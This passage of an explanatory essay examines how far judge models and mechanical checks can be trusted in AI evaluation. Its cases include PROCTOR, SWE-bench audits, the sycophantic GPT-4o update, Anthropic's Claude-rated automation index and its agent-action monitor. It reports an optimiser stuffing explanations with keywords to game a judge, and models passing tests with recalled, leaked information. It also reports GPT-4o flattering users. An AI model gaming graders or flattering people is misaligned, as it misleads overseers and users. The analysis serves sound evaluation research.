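where p is the proposed change, M is the result of a set of mechanical checks, and T is the Teacher's verdict. If M is 0, the change fails whatever the Teacher thinks. The mechanical checks count the edits and examples in the change, search for text that tells the model to open files or run commands, and confirm that the new instructions still specify output in the right format. After applying a change, the software runs the test cases again and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

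In about fifty rounds of changes, these controls stopped or reversed thirteen. In six of the thirteen, the Teacher had approved a change that then made the system worse, in one case lowering the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases are a good reason to retest changes rather than trust the Teacher's approval, even though retesting is expensive. In one run that Wahi measured, retesting used about 3,000 times as much text processing as diagnosing, drafting and reviewing the change.

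The judge still has more power in PROCTOR than the rule suggests. The rule compares two pass rates, but in the two sets of free-form contract work, a judge model decides whether each case passes. In the sets about company rules, a model decides whether the system's reasons match the reviewer's. One optimiser found that certain keywords made this judge more likely to accept an explanation, and filled every explanation with them. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no better at finding faulty clauses. A rule that keeps any change with a higher pass rate would have kept this change.

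The count of thirteen also needs some care. In one passage, Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the deleted rubric, but the table of automatic rejections includes the same incident. Two other rejections stopped changes that followed the optimiser's instructions, because the instructions allowed up to three new examples per round and the mechanical check allowed only one.

Wahi presents the study as a field report, and it can't show how much the rule improved the systems' performance. It has one author and covers one family of models, and outsiders can't inspect the systems. Most sets have fewer than 20 cases. Wahi's team also tuned a model to match engineers' ratings on 15 of the 54 code directories, then used the model's ratings as the reference for the other 39. The best evidence that the changes carried over to new cases comes from the largest set, where the system passed nine more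 of the 81 cases used for improvement and two more of the 19 held back.

### Tests that reject correct work

Flattery doesn't affect a mechanical check, but the check can still give the wrong result. Wahi's software tested whether a system had found the right passage in a contract by comparing the system's quotation with a reference. It divided the number of different words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reference is a clause of 40 different words and the system quotes only the 18 that matter, the score is 18/40, or 0.45, so the quotation fails even though a human reviewer would accept it.

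The same thing could happen with drug advice. A developer who wanted a rule that clever wording couldn't get around might block every answer that mentions ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. This would block answer B, which recommends ibuprofen, but also answer A, which warns against it.

SWE-bench Verified shows how far such errors can spread. Developers long used this set of 500 programming tasks, taken from real open-source projects, to compare coding models. A model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then determine whether the fix passes, without any judge model. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each one.

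OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working fix under any other name failed. In 26 more, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

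OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain others. Looking mainly at failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it can easily miss tests that accept bad work.

Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it examined had been trained on some of the tasks or solutions. Like the agents that opened the answer file, these models could pass by using information that wasn't in the task descriptions.

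OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80.3 points, so at least 10 must have come from broken tasks.

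Language models helped find these faults. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents then examined the code, ran the tests and looked at how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision and confirmed 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The largest difference concerned tests that were too weak, which the engineers identified as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The agents therefore seem useful for finding doubtful tests, but less reliable at noticing what a test fails to check.

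These audits limit how far Wahi's rule can apply. A program that counts examples checks exactly what its rule is about, and a wrong rejection only means another attempt. The hidden tests are meant to establish whether a fix works, but some of them instead check whether it resembles the original programmer's fix. If a developer used such tests as rewards, training would penalise working solutions and teach the model to guess names. The authority of a mechanical check, like that of a judge model, has to come from evidence that it measures the right thing. The check's results are at least repeatable, so an error is easier to confirm once somebody suspects it.

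### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the company released it despite concerns among its staff. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

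OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

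A small change in the weights can be enough to change which answer wins. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on users' ratings. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, even though the company's Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against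 the good results and released the update because users had responded well.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

The episode provides limited evidence about judge models. OpenAI doesn't state whether judge models scored the test questions, and people produced the signals that it blames or relied on most. Many users had given quick approval, while a few expert testers had felt uneasy in a way they couldn't quantify. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so this case can't establish that deferring to them would generally improve its decisions.

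Before the episode, OpenAI already used safety tests to block releases, but it used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. Afterwards, it promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as possible reasons to stop a release, and to act on testers' concerns even when the measured results look good. It also began adding tests for flattery to the release process. These changes give human doubts more authority than they had in April, but OpenAI didn't say who would decide when a doubt is serious enough, so the company still decides how much its promise means in practice.

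### When Claude rates Claude's work

A company's own model can also supply evidence about the company. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

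*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to assess AI-generated work.

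A biased rating could lean either way, because a high figure advertises Claude's abilities but also gives people who worry about the pace of AI development a reason to intervene. Using a separate Claude model as the rater doesn't remove the risk of shared mistakes, since models with similar training tend to make similar ones.

The February figure is some evidence that the August figure is not greatly exaggerated. If the same model rated both months, it put less than 1% of February's work at the "leads" level. Assuming that little of that month's work really was at this level, the model wrongly placed at most about 1% of the rest there. With the same error rate in August, the true share would be at least 25%. But the error rate may have been higher in August, because much more of the work may have fallen just below the boundary, where mistakes are easier to make. Anthropic could test this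 by asking staff who know the work to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

Asking the staff would also leave some questions unanswered. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

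Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes an external review that METR published in November 2026, based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports the general claim that development has accelerated, but it can't confirm the 26% figure because it doesn't measure the share of work that Claude leads.

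Anthropic also controlled how much of METR's evidence the public could see. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defends them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for some of its conclusions. That is still better than relying on Claude's judgement alone, because METR was free to reach its own conclusions.

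### Approving what agents do

Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on the automated checking of AI agents. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000.

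This is the rate at which the monitor blocks actions, not its error rate. The figure would be the same whether 21,000 actions were harmful and the monitor blocked exactly those, or 42,000 were harmful and it blocked only half of them. The figure also doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

A second system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that these go to further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent reach people. Automated review therefore makes the final decision on roughly 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts. This may be a sensible use of people's time if the review puts the worst cases first. To check whether it does, Anthropic would need people to examine a random sample of the transcripts that the system ranked lower, and of those that it never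 flagged.

### Written limits on a judge

Before relying on a judge model, a developer can decide and write down what it may be used for. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for this. "LLJ" stands for LLM judge, and the cards follow earlier proposals for documents that describe a dataset or a model to its users.

The form has 45 questions on five cards. The first card covers the setting, including the known risks and the people who will use the results. The second asks what quality the judge is meant to measure and whether it should be evaluated at all. It also asks how the developer chose and validated the criteria, what they miss, and whose values they reflect. The third covers tests of different models and instructions, and asks when and why the developer stopped making changes. The remaining two cover the final system and the evidence that its scores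 are valid. The last questions are about harm that could result from incorrect scores or from using the scores to make decisions.

Chehbouni and colleagues base this on the psychologist Samuel Messick's broad idea of validity, which covers the consequences of using a test as well as its accuracy. A judge model that is acceptable for monitoring progress may therefore need much stronger evidence before a developer uses it to approve a release. OpenAI explains why in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, where it says that its benchmark results inform release decisions and that flawed results can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use.

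The cards would have helped with some of the failures in these reports. One question on them is how the developer calculates the final score. If Wahi's team had answered it completely, they would have written that the software records a 3 whenever it can't read the judge's output, and might have noticed the danger. But they could easily have left it out, because nobody had thought of this code as part of the measurement. Many of these failures came from things the developers didn't know about their systems, and so couldn't have put on a card.

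The cards also leave the judge's power largely undefined. Of the 45 questions, one covers whether a person takes part in the evaluation, and another covers the risks of using the results to guide decisions. None covers who can overturn a verdict, on what grounds, or who is responsible for the result if nobody overturns it. A developer could therefore complete every card and still blame the judge when something goes wrong, which is the shift of responsibility that Coyne warns about.

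Another question could be who may set a verdict aside and what they need to show. In PROCTOR, a program can set aside the Teacher's approval if it finds that a change breaks a fixed limit or lowers the pass rate. Before the GPT-4o update was released, expert testers could raise doubts, but their doubts alone weren't enough to stop the release.
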